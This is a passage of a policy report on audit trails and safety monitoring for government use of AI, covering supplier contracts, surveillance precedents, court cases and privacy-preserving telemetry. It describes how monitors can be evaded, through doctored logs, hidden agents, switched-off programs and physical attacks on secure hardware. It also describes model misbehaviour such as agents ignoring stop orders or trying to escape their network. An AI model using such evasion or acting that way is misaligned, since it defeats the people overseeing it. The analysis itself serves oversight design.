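OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes some of the text, which allows use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI claims the deal still has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's, because the company keeps control of the technical safeguards.

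| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | What the usage policy allows | All lawful purposes, with some written limits |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
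| Who runs the safety filters | A limited monitor that Anthropic can't access | OpenAI, which can also update them |
| Supplier's staff | No direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model | Cleared engineers and safety researchers |
| What the supplier can stop | Nothing after delivery | OpenAI may end the contract if the government breaks it |

On paper, OpenAI can see more than Anthropic could. It expects to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers, programs that screen how people use the model. But the post doesn't mention whether the cleared staff may read prompts, how long the logs are kept, or whom an employee may tell about a breach. An engineer who found unlawful surveillance in classified prompts could not take them to a journalist, or perhaps to a manager without the right clearance.

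Enforcing the surveillance clause that OpenAI and the Pentagon added on 2 March also depends on records. The clause covers commercially bought data, which was one of Amodei's main concerns, and the two parties also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. But the clause bans only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance of Americans. To prove intent, someone would need the prompt and the name of the person who wrote it, and OpenAI has not published any clause that guarantees it access to either.

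OpenAI also says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons laws even if they change. The published text specifies the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. For surveillance, it mostly names existing laws and refers to "applicable" ones, so the government's lawyers might read it as allowing whatever the law allows at the time.

Other suppliers' terms are harder to establish. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and those that signed after his January order presumably accepted "any lawful use". That phrase imposes at least some limits in a democracy with working courts, but it would impose very few on the Moscow police, who can search for a protester's face without breaking Russia's biometric data law.

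### Three precedents from surveillance technology

Companies that sell surveillance tools have faced these questions for longer than AI suppliers have. Two of the cases below involve spyware and phone-unlocking tools, and the third involves both cloud storage and AI services.

NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, has long claimed that it does not operate Pegasus for its government customers and has no access to data about their targets. It says customers must provide this information when it investigates suspected misuse, and that it can shut down their systems. The customer therefore holds the records, and NSO can inspect them only once it suspects misuse.

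The suspicion has often come from outsiders who examined victims' phones, notably Amnesty International and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Court documents unsealed in 2024 in WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO revealed that the company had cut off ten customers for abuse. WhatsApp also disputed NSO's claim to be detached from its customers' operations, saying that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest.

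In at least one case, NSO seems to have learned of misuse without a newspaper's help, though not necessarily from logs. In August 2020 it passed on a warning that someone might have used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyer in London. A Citizen Lab researcher raised the alarm at about the same time. An English judge later found that agents of the ruler had been responsible, and NSO told the court that it had ended the customer's contract.

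With Cellebrite, another Israeli company, outside research clearly came before the company's own investigation. In December 2024 Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's tools to unlock the phones of journalists and activists, and had sometimes then installed spyware. Amnesty's evidence included forensic traces on the phones. Cellebrite investigated the claims, and in February 2025 it stopped what it called the "relevant customers" from using its products. It has not claimed that its own data alerted it.

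A supplier can learn a lot about how a customer uses its services without reading the customer's files, as a review by Microsoft showed. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and in September it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had relied on the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the reporting, including details of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands.

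Microsoft had most likely held many of those records for months. In May 2025, after an earlier review, it said it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The later review went further after journalists told Microsoft where to look, and Smith said The Guardian had sources that Microsoft did not. An AI supplier could likewise use bills and usage figures to investigate an accusation against a ministry. But someone has to make the accusation first, which is much less likely in countries that imprison journalists for doing so.

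### How easily a customer can leave

A supplier that discovers misuse can threaten to leave, but the operator may already have a replacement in mind. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon had a new agreement with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic.

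Replacing the software takes longer than signing a contract. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* estimated that the Pentagon would need at least three months to remove Claude. It cited Defense One's explanation that operators would have to reconfigure their data and check that the new models worked as expected. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days. A supplier therefore has the most leverage when a customer already depends on its model and is doing urgent work. The Pentagon most feared a supplier's veto in those same circumstances.

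Even if every commercial supplier insisted on an audit trail, a government could still download an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2026 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. An operator that refused a supplier's conditions would wait only about that long, on average, for an equally capable open-weight model. It might not have to wait at all for a task such as summarising plate sightings, which hardly needs the best model. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model during its own investigation.

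In the made-up example of the ruler's choice, a complete audit trail left him 2.4 units a year worse off. Suppose the best closed model is worth 10 units a year to him and an open-weight model is worth 9. If the closed model's supplier insists on the trail, he gets 7.6 units by agreeing and 9 by switching, so he switches. Leaving aside the one-off cost of switching, he would agree only if the open-weight model were worth less than 7.6 to him.

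The gap may be wider in practice, because the operator has to find hardware and staff to run the model, and export controls may limit the hardware it can buy. But a supplier that asks for too much may also endanger AI safety. It may lose a customer whose prompts it could at least partly see, and the same ministry may then run an open-weight model that no outsider can monitor or switch off.

### Reasons not to look

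Suppliers also have commercial reasons not to audit their customers. An audit costs money, may drive the customer away, and can reveal misuse that the supplier would rather not know about. A supplier that never inspects the logs can truthfully say it had no evidence of misuse. Axon made a selling point of keeping no drafts, and other suppliers could compete in the same way.

Some companies do give up revenue. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million by keeping its two bans, and Amodei claims that it earlier gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Those decisions were about who could use Claude and for what, and neither required Anthropic to examine a government's records and accuse it of wrongdoing.

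A government may also have good reasons for refusing a supplier's demands. An intelligence service's prompts reveal whom it is watching and what it doesn't know, and a foreign supplier might leak them or have to hand them over to its own government. If the Pentagon can treat an American company as a security risk partly because it trains the model, a ministry in Africa or Asia has at least as good a reason to keep an American or Chinese company away from its logs. A repressive government can give the same reason, and the supplier can't tell whether to believe it without seeing the logs.

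## Pressure from courts, foreign governments and lenders

A ministry can escape its supplier's conditions by downloading an open-weight model, but it can't so easily replace the court that rules on its searches, the country that designs its chips or the bank that finances its budget. Each of these outsiders can change a different term in the earlier inequality, in which the ruler keeps an audit trail if B + q·d·h > C + p·L. In the made-up example, the left side is 2.4 units smaller than the right.

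| Effect of the tool | Change to the inequality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a missing record costly | Adds a penalty, M, to the left side | A court assumes the worst, or a lender withholds money |
| Makes a kept record cheaper | Lowers C or L | A donor pays for the storage |
| Makes the operator bear more of the harm | Raises h | A foreign court awards damages to a victim |

Paying for the trail doesn't change the ruler's choice, because even with C at zero he gains 3.6 from a complete trail and loses 5. The harm he bears would have to rise from 20 to more than 100 to change it. A penalty for not keeping the trail would need to be worth only a little more than 2.4 a year, provided he must choose between a complete trail and none. If he can log selectively, half a trail is worth 2.3 to him, and moving from there to a complete one leaves him 4.7 worse off. An outsider who punishes only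 the total absence of logs will therefore get just the half that the ruler already wanted to keep.

Some pressure can backfire. If a court can order the police to disclose records but can do nothing when they reply that none exist, the chance of disclosure (p) rises while the penalty for having no records (M) stays at zero. The ruler then has more reason to keep none.

### The man with the cardboard figure

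On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist holding a protest banner. Police found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel. They identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a metro station on 30 August. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to give notice of his demonstration.

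*Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), heard by the European Court of Human Rights, involves both AI and a repressive state, unlike most of the evidence so far. Glukhin said the police had told him that the metro's facial-recognition cameras had identified him, but the police report mentioned only "operational-search activities".

Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition or to show the applicant any such record, and the judges acknowledged that this made his claim hard to prove. They asked the Russian government specifically about the technology, and it did not comment, so they relied on indirect evidence. Nothing in the photographs or video revealed his name, and nobody had offered another explanation for how quickly the police identified him. The government had also defended its actions by citing a decree on metro cameras that detect and identify people,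 which the judges took as an implicit admission that the police had used facial recognition.

They also noted many similar cases. OVD-Info, a Russian rights group, had reported that police paperwork on protesters never mentioned the use of facial recognition. The group thought officers might prefer not to document it because its legal status was unclear.

The Court accepted "in the particular circumstances of the case" that the police had used the technology to identify Glukhin and to find him. It ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

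The Court had strong doubts about a law that set no limits on when police could use facial recognition, but it ruled against Russia because using such an intrusive tool on a peaceful protester was not "necessary in a democratic society". The missing record was not itself the violation, so even a perfect log would not have saved the government's case, and it would have made Glukhin's easier to prove.

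### Counting the gap against whoever left it

Lawyers call this reasoning an adverse inference. A court assumes that evidence a party failed to keep or produce would have hurt that party. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights used a related argument in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), a case about a forced disappearance. It held that a state cannot defend itself by pointing to a lack of proof when nobody can obtain that proof without the state's cooperation.

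US federal courts are more cautious in civil cases. When a party loses electronic data it should have preserved, a judge may tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

A missing log is weak evidence of deliberate avoidance, so a court that presumed bad faith from the gap alone would usually be wrong and would penalise honest but disorganised operators. The better argument for a broad presumption is that it gives operators with nothing to hide a good reason to keep logs. A fair rule might apply the presumption only where the law required a log or where keeping one would have been easy, and let the operator answer with other evidence.

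For an AI agent, a court could presume that the operator ordered whatever the agent did. In the police example, a force that kept the prompt could show that nobody had asked for the phone locations. A force that had deleted it would be treated as having ordered the search. Even an unscrupulous commander would then gain something from logging. Such a presumption goes further than any of the rulings above, and its effect would depend on how likely a lawsuit is. If the yearly chance of a lawsuit is 5% and the ruler would lose 50 units under the presumption, M is 2.5. That is barely enough to make him prefer a complete trail to none, and far too little to make him give up selective logging.

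### Records for an independent reader

The European Court of Human Rights has been more explicit about records in cases on secret surveillance, though none of them was decided on a question about AI. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which British intelligence collected huge volumes of messages and searched them with "selectors", such as email addresses. The Court's general principles call for detailed records at each stage so that an independent body can supervise the process.

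The British system already kept fairly good records. Whenever analysts added a selector, they had to choose a justification from a menu and explain in their own words why the search was necessary and proportionate. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, an outside overseer, could search and audit these entries, and in 2016 was "impressed by the quality of the statements". Police officers who type "investigation" into Flock have no comparable overseer reading their entries, which may explain much of the difference in quality.

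The United Kingdom still lost the case. A minister had approved the interception, rather than someone independent of the government. Analysts could also use selectors linked to identifiable people without prior approval, and the Court held that recording a reason and having the commissioner review it later did not make up for this. The same reasoning would require someone to authorise an AI agent's search of phone locations beforehand, as well as a log of the search.

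The ruling on Bulgaria in *Ekimdzhiev and Others* shows another way to bring a case when proof is missing. Two lawyers and two non-governmental organisations challenged the surveillance law as a whole, without claiming that anyone had spied on them. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note on the Court’s case-law 258* (2022), the Court found gaps in the rules on storing, accessing, using and destroying surveillance data, and overseers without enough independence, competence or power. It also thought that weak safeguards were at least partly responsible for Bulgaria's recurring surveillance scandals. The note doesn't list a missing log among the defects, but an overseer can hardly check who accessed the data if nothing records it, so closing the gaps would in practice require some form of audit trail.

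Challenging the law itself is a good way to contest secret AI systems, because someone who cannot find out whether a model searched for her can still challenge the rules that let it search without keeping a record.

### A judgment that nobody enforces

The Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, excluded Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September, before Glukhin won his case. It remains legally responsible for violations before then, including those of Glukhin's rights.

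Russian law now forbids enforcing any judgment of the European Court of Human Rights that became final after 15 March 2022. This includes the Glukhin judgment, which became final in October 2023. Tony Vaughan, a British member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, puts Russia's unpaid awards at more than €3.3 billion (*How to ensure the implementation of judgments of the European Court*, September 2026). The Council closed 133 Russian cases in 2021, three in 2022 and none since, according to its *Supervision of the execution of cases against the Russian Federation*. At the end of 2025, 3,025 were pending. In *How to ensure that the Russian Federation implements the judgments* (2025), Vaughan considered it very unlikely that the Council's present strategy would change this in the short to medium term.

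Police in Moscow appear to have kept using facial recognition. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) cites a rights group whose 19-year-old client was stopped in the metro while contesting his draft. About 20 other young men were reportedly being held with him. The group told The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, that when a man appeals, the enlistment office forwards his data, listing him as an alleged draft dodger, and the police software then flags him. These claims come from rights groups, but several groups reported similar detentions.

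Vaughan's committee has proposed that member states go further by letting people enforce the Court's awards against Russia in those states' courts, and by sanctioning individual officials. But the sanctions would cover only killings, torture, and slavery or forced labour, so they would not apply to an official who had ordered the facial recognition of protesters.

Courts abroad can sometimes act without such new laws. Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, sued Saudi Arabia over the hacking of his phones with Pegasus. In 2022 the High Court in London rejected the kingdom's claim to immunity, and in January 2026 it awarded him more than £3 million. The evidence came largely from traces on his phones, so the Saudi government's silence about its own records did not protect it. A similar judgment over damage done by a government's AI agent would raise h, the harm the operator bears.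 But the claimant would first have to trace the damage to that government. If the government then refused to pay, most of its property abroad would still be legally protected from seizure.

### What American export terms protect

The United States has more direct leverage over governments that want large data centres, because American companies design most of the advanced chips. It could make logging a condition of supply, but its published terms concentrate on keeping the technology away from China and other rivals.

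The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asks groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Its examples of applications include law, defence and government administration. Selected packages can get official promotion, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal finance.

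In return, companies must show that they are not based in or controlled by a "country of concern", and explain how they will comply with export controls. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. The Commerce Department also considers who will use the technology, and for what, when it assesses a package's national security posture. Neither the eligibility rules nor the selection criteria require the buyer to keep an audit trail or respect human rights, and applicants do not have to name a buyer.

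The cybersecurity criterion comes closest to requiring audit trails. It mentions American standards such as NIST Special Publication 800-53B, whose baseline controls include logging events, protecting the logs and reviewing them. A package built to that standard would probably include decent logging software. But the programme also accepts comparable frameworks, and a security log held by an interior ministry does not expose wrongdoing by the minister.

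The Gulf agreements, as officials have described them, also protect against the diversion of chips to rivals but not against domestic abuse. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised strong protections against the diversion of American technology. That November the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The full terms are not public, but a police force in Abu Dhabi could presumably use the chips to track dissidents without breaching them, as long as the chips stayed where they were supposed to be.

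The requirements show that rich autocracies will accept some outside reporting in exchange for chips. American rules have also allowed licensing officials to consider human rights for most controlled goods since 2020. Adding a duty to keep logs would therefore be a smaller legal change than it sounds.

Washington may not want to make audit logs a condition of its AI exports programme. The programme exists to win markets from Chinese competitors, and each condition makes the American offer less attractive. A Gulf government would also have good reason to fear that American intelligence agencies would exploit a log open to American inspectors.

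### Sanctions on spyware firms

Governments can punish the supplier, as the US has done with spyware companies. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group on its Entity List, which stops American firms from selling to it without a licence. The department added Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware, in 2023. In 2024 the Treasury went further and imposed financial sanctions on several companies and seven people connected with Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian.

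These measures seem to have hurt the spyware companies. NSO struggled with its debts, cut about 100 jobs in 2022 and said it would focus on customers in NATO countries. Within weeks of the Entity List decision, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its firms could export such tools from 102 to 37. Intellexa was harder to stop. Recorded Future, a security company, saw activity from Intellexa's Predator spyware decline after the exposure and sanctions, but later found new servers and signs of new customers.

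American policy has since softened. In August 2025 the US immigration agency revived a suspended contract with Paragon, another spyware maker founded in Israel. In December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven Intellexa figures, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group. If they had, the sanctions worked as intended on those three. But a supplier deciding whether to risk selling to a repressive government may conclude that any punishment won't last.

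Britain and France launched a gentler approach, the Pall Mall Process, in 2024. It produced a voluntary code of practice in April 2025, in which more than 20 states committed to better control of how they buy, use and export hacking tools. Public evidence that the code has changed any government's conduct is hard to find, and the states with the worst records have little reason to join.

The sanctions' visible effect was almost entirely on who sold spyware to whom. Governments that lost access to Pegasus are not known to have started keeping better records, and some found another seller. Sanctions of this kind can make suppliers more selective, but they don't penalize customers for missing logs unless the sanctioning state judges whether a sale was responsible by whether the customer keeps them.

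### Lenders and the look of reform

Aid donors and development banks have pressed governments for decades to install systems that record public spending. The evidence below concerns budgets and accounts, not AI. In a 2011 comparison of countries, Paolo de Renzio, Matt Andrews and Zac Mills found that those with more donor support for such reforms had somewhat better financial systems. The link was weak, and they could not establish that the support had caused the improvement.

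In a 2010 study of 31 African countries, Andrews found that governments were better at making budgets than at carrying them out, and that their practice lagged behind their new laws and procedures. He also found that processes worked better when they involved only a few officials. A finance ministry needs only a handful of experts to pass a model budget law, but hundreds of offices have to follow it.

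Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock explain this as "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government adopts the form of a successful institution without its function. Governments do this because outsiders reward visible changes, such as a new law or computer system, and seldom check whether anything works differently. Officials may sincerely want the reform but lack the staff for it, while the appearance of reform keeps the money coming and removes the pressure to do better.

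Malawi's IFMIS looked sound on paper, and donors had supported the reforms around it, but it did not prevent the Cashgate fraud. Donors then froze roughly $150 million in aid, and Britain paid for the Baker Tilly audit. Malawian courts convicted several people, including a senior civil servant. The freeze probably raised the penalty for concealment, but only after the fraud had become public, and ordinary Malawians bore much of the cost because the state had less money to spend.

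A lender that asks for an "AI audit trail" will probably get a log that nobody reads. Producing one takes little effort, and the software may do it by default. To reward logs that work, the lender would have to test whether the log helps expose misuse. It could have a trusted official make an unauthorised search without warning and see whether the overseer notices, or compare a sample of entries with case files. Unannounced visits exposed the nurses' absences in Udaipur in much the same way. Such tests also make selective logging harder if the lender chooses which accounts to test.

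Lenders have the most difficulty pressing for audit trails in the security services. The World Bank's founding agreement bars it from interfering in a member's political affairs, and its reforms usually reach the treasury long before they reach the secret police. A government can also borrow elsewhere. Ecuador, for example, built its ECU-911 camera network with Chinese loans and equipment.

### Which tools suit which states

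| Kind of state | Most promising tool | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent on aid | Money tied to tests of whether logs work | Imitation; other lenders; harm to the public |
| Bound by a treaty it wants to keep | Court rulings and adverse inferences | Slow cases; small awards |
| Rich and autocratic | Conditions on chips and data centres | Exporters' commercial and strategic interests |
| Great power | Sanctions on individual officials | Retaliation; officials who never travel |

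These judgments are inferences from cases that mostly did not concern audit trails. Outside pressure is most likely to work on treaty-bound states, because they already accept that an outsider may rule against them. Bulgaria improved its surveillance law after losing one case, but the changes were insufficient and it lost the next. Even in treaty-bound states, an award the size of Glukhin's would be too small to matter to a ministry's budget, so the pressure comes from embarrassment and from domestic judges who follow the Court. That pressure works only while the government wants to stay in the treaty, and it can fail even then. Turkey has remained a member but refused to free the philanthropist Osman Kavala after the Court called for his release in 2019, and in 2022 the Court found that Turkey had failed to comply.

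Aid can pay for audit logs in poor countries, and possibly for competent reviewers. That would help a government that lacks money or skill more than one that is hiding something. Lenders often can't tell which kind of government they are dealing with, so it seems sensible to offer help first and attach penalties later.

Rich autocracies don't need loans, but they want American chips, and losing them would threaten far more than one surveillance system. A chip exporter could set M well above 4.7. The threat to withhold chips is probably the strongest unused tool, but it would weaken as Chinese chips improve. It also works only against large computing projects, because a police force can search number plates with a small model on hardware it already owns.

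Little of this pressure works against a great power. Russia withdrew from the Court, China has its own models and lenders, and no one is likely to withhold chips from the United States. A great power will keep a complete audit trail only if its rulers value the control the trail gives them, or come to fear their own AI systems enough to want the evidence.

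## Recording the model's behaviour but not the officials' decisions

A ruler who fears his own AI systems, but fears a future trial more, might still accept part of an audit trail. He could share safety telemetry, which is data about how the model behaved, with people who look for model misbehaviour, but withhold the accountability record, which shows what officials ordered, searched for or decided. He would then get warnings about a dangerous model while revealing little about his government's conduct.

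The operator could leave out the accountability record, have a court keep it under seal, or encrypt it so that several people must cooperate to read it. Leaving it out suits the ruler best, but then nobody can consult it after a serious alarm. Sealing or encrypting it keeps that option. In the made-up example of the ruler's choice, even a complete trail was worth keeping if exposure was unlikely enough, and a seal might make it so. But a sealed record may outlast the regime, as the Stasi's files did.

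Outsiders are certain to see the telemetry, so it has to contain almost nothing that could hurt the ruler. In the same example, evidence of model misbehaviour is worth 0.6 units a year to him. If the telemetry costs 0.3 to run, he gains only if he expects to lose less than 0.3 from what it reveals.

### Sorting the log entry

The fields of the police agent's log entry, plus a few that a safety investigator would want, sort roughly as follows:

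| Part of the record | Treatment | What leaves the operator's network |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Share | A fingerprint of the exact build |
| Errors and refusals | Share | Daily totals |
| Attempts to exceed permissions | Share | Kind of limit, number of attempts, whether any succeeded |
| Tools called | Reduce | "Database search" or "file transfer", without the database's name |
| Network destinations | Reduce | On or off the permitted list, and the kind of server |
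| Time and amount of data | Reduce | The day, and a range such as 1 to 10 megabytes |
| Prompt and stated purpose | Withhold | Nothing |
| User and approver | Withhold | Nothing |
| Data touched, including the target | Withhold | Nothing |
| Output and written reasoning | Withhold | Nothing |

Even fields that look safe can reveal what officials are doing. A ministry might call its customised model "protest-triage", so the telemetry should identify the build by a fingerprint rather than by name. Refusal counts also partly measure officials' behaviour, because a refusal often means that an official asked for something the supplier had trained the model to decline. A daily total for the whole ministry at least doesn't show who asked or what they asked for.

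How far to reduce the middle group is a matter of judgement. The words "phone-location portal" would reveal that the police have one. But if the telemetry lists it only as an "external data source", the safety reader can't tell a search of someone's movements from a check of the weather forecast.

The most serious loss is the model's written reasoning. Investigators at OpenAI relied on transcripts to work out what the company's agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. But a model usually starts its reasoning by restating its task, and a line like "the detective wants this driver's movements since January" reveals as much about the official's request as the prompt does.

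### Six techniques and the trust each one needs

| Technique | What it hides | What someone must still trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts computed inside the operator's network | Everything except the alert | That the program sees the real log | Suppliers announced business versions in 2026 |
| Automated grouping of conversations | Individual conversations | The models that write and check the summaries | In use since 2024, with known weaknesses |
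| Secure hardware | Everything except the result of an agreed check | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | On sale, but open to physical attack |
| Commitments | The record, until its owner reveals it | That the record was true to begin with | Standard cryptography |
| Split keys | The record, until enough key holders agree | That the holders resist threats and bribes | Standard cryptography |
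| Zero-knowledge proofs | Everything except the truth of one statement | That the log behind the statement is genuine | Practical for simple statements |

Much of this technology exists because ordinary businesses also want to keep their prompts private. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required business users of its Fable 5 model to let the company keep their conversations for 30 days, and many businesses declined to use the model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Little of the work below concerns governments, and none of it reports a trial with a repressive government.

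### Alerts from inside the operator's network

In the simplest design, a program inside the ministry's network reads the full log, compares it with agreed rules and sends out short alerts. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews a commercial version called Private Safety Processing. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's own encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity, while the customer sees the whole alert and can choose to share the content, for example to appeal. The risks OpenAI wants to catch include model misbehaviour, such as a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

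Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan, in which monitoring data sits in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic developed the scheme with more than 100 customers, some in the public sector, and plans to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a security chief at Wells Fargo says the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection.

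*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise that a supplier's employees can't see the data is weaker than a promise that its systems can't. The scanning software has to read the content somewhere, and at the time neither company had explained how it did this. A ministry would want to know what else that software might send back to the supplier.

The safety body has the opposite worry, that a ministry might give the program a doctored log or hide a second agent from it, whereas Wells Fargo presumably wants to know if someone is misusing its account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates verifying that a state's declared uses are what it claims from verifying that it has no undeclared ones. It outlines ways to do both, from devices that intercept the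 data passing between AI chips to whistleblower programmes, but only for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A police agent on a few servers falls far below that scale.

The operator can also switch the program off. As a partial remedy, the program can number its messages and send one every day, even when there is nothing to report. If a message is missing, the safety body knows that something stopped, although an ordinary fault could also be the cause.

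### Grouping conversations that nobody reads

Anthropic's Clio system shows that a supplier can study how its model is used without people reading conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and another check by a model removes any description that still contains private information. An analyst might see that many people use Claude to debug code, but not who they are. In a test with almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true categories with 94% accuracy. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

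Clio also helped Anthropic catch abuse that no single conversation revealed, such as a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. But for this safety work Anthropic dropped two of the privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff could trace results back to accounts. This suggests a problem with the proposal to separate the two kinds of record, because even a company that had designed a tool around privacy needed to identify accounts to act on what it found.

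The privacy protections are also weaker than they looked. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations designed to make it leak private information. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical conversations they targeted, and the histories they extracted were almost always correct. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described further protections it was exploring. It has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it, and third-party auditors of that pilot could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations to expose someone. Within a government, a rival agency with access to the same AI system could carry out such an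 attack.

In the pilot, the outside researchers saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic also found that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

Newer systems offer a mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) summarises chatbot use under differential privacy, a rule that limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) combines the same rule with secure hardware so that outsiders can check the processing. If D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ in just one, and S is any set of possible results, the basic form of the rule is

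P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε means more privacy, which protects a journalist whose name appears in one prompt but also hides a single dangerous act by a model. Suppose ε is 1 and the result is an alarm that goes off by mistake on 1% of quiet days. On a day when one agent in one conversation tries to break out of its network, the alarm has at most a 2.7% chance of going off. If five agents try in five conversations, the limit rises above 100% and no longer restricts how likely the alarm is to go off. Summaries of this kind can reveal a fault that recurs, but they are close to useless for a single serious incident. Clio has the same weakness because it discards small groups, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it can't identify rare behaviour.

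### An agreed check inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a shielded area of a computer chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware encrypts the memory so that the machine's own operating system can't read it, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a fingerprint of the software it loaded. An outsider can compare this fingerprint with that of an agreed program, a step called remote attestation.

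A ministry and a safety body could use this hardware to examine a log that only the ministry may read. They would first agree on a checking program and publish its fingerprint. The ministry would then load its encrypted log into the hardware, which would run the program and release only the result, with a signed certificate linking it to that program and log.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for a related task, letting an auditor test a model without seeing its parameters or showing its owner the test questions. The prototype worked with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, but slowly. Processing 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words a model handles) cost $5.80 in the secure hardware, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with secure modes could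 bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost.

A ministry would also want proof that the hardware isn't leaking its secrets. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes CORDE, a system designed to provide it. Before any of a user's data leaves the secure hardware, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log the user can inspect. In a standard test, this added 0.44% to the time an AI agent spent on its tasks. If the ministry were the user, it could read every message sent to the safety body and confirm that none contained a name. However, CORDE doesn't guarantee that the safety body receives every alert it should.

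The biggest obstacle is that someone with physical access to the machine can defeat the protections of current chips, as researchers showed in 2025. Stealing a chip's signing key in this way "completely invalidates attestation guarantees", according to *πCreds* (2026), because the thief can then sign certificates for checks that never ran. Chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand such attacks, although Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what this hardware is supposed to protect against. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

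If a bank rents a cloud company's computers, an attacker would have to get into the data centre, whereas a ministry that owns the building already has access. The check would therefore have to run somewhere neither side controls alone. Baker and colleagues note that small computing clusters that both parties can physically secure still have to be built. Software updates are also awkward, because each one changes the program's fingerprint and both sides have to approve it again. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, lists updates among the open challenges.

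### Fixing a record now and opening it later

A cryptographic commitment lets the ministry fix what its log contains without showing it to anyone. The ministry computes

c = H(r, e)

where e is the log entry, r is a long random number and H is the fingerprint function described earlier. It gives c to the safety body and keeps e and r. The safety body can't work out the entry from c, and the ministry can't later produce a different entry that matches. To open the commitment, the ministry hands over e and r.

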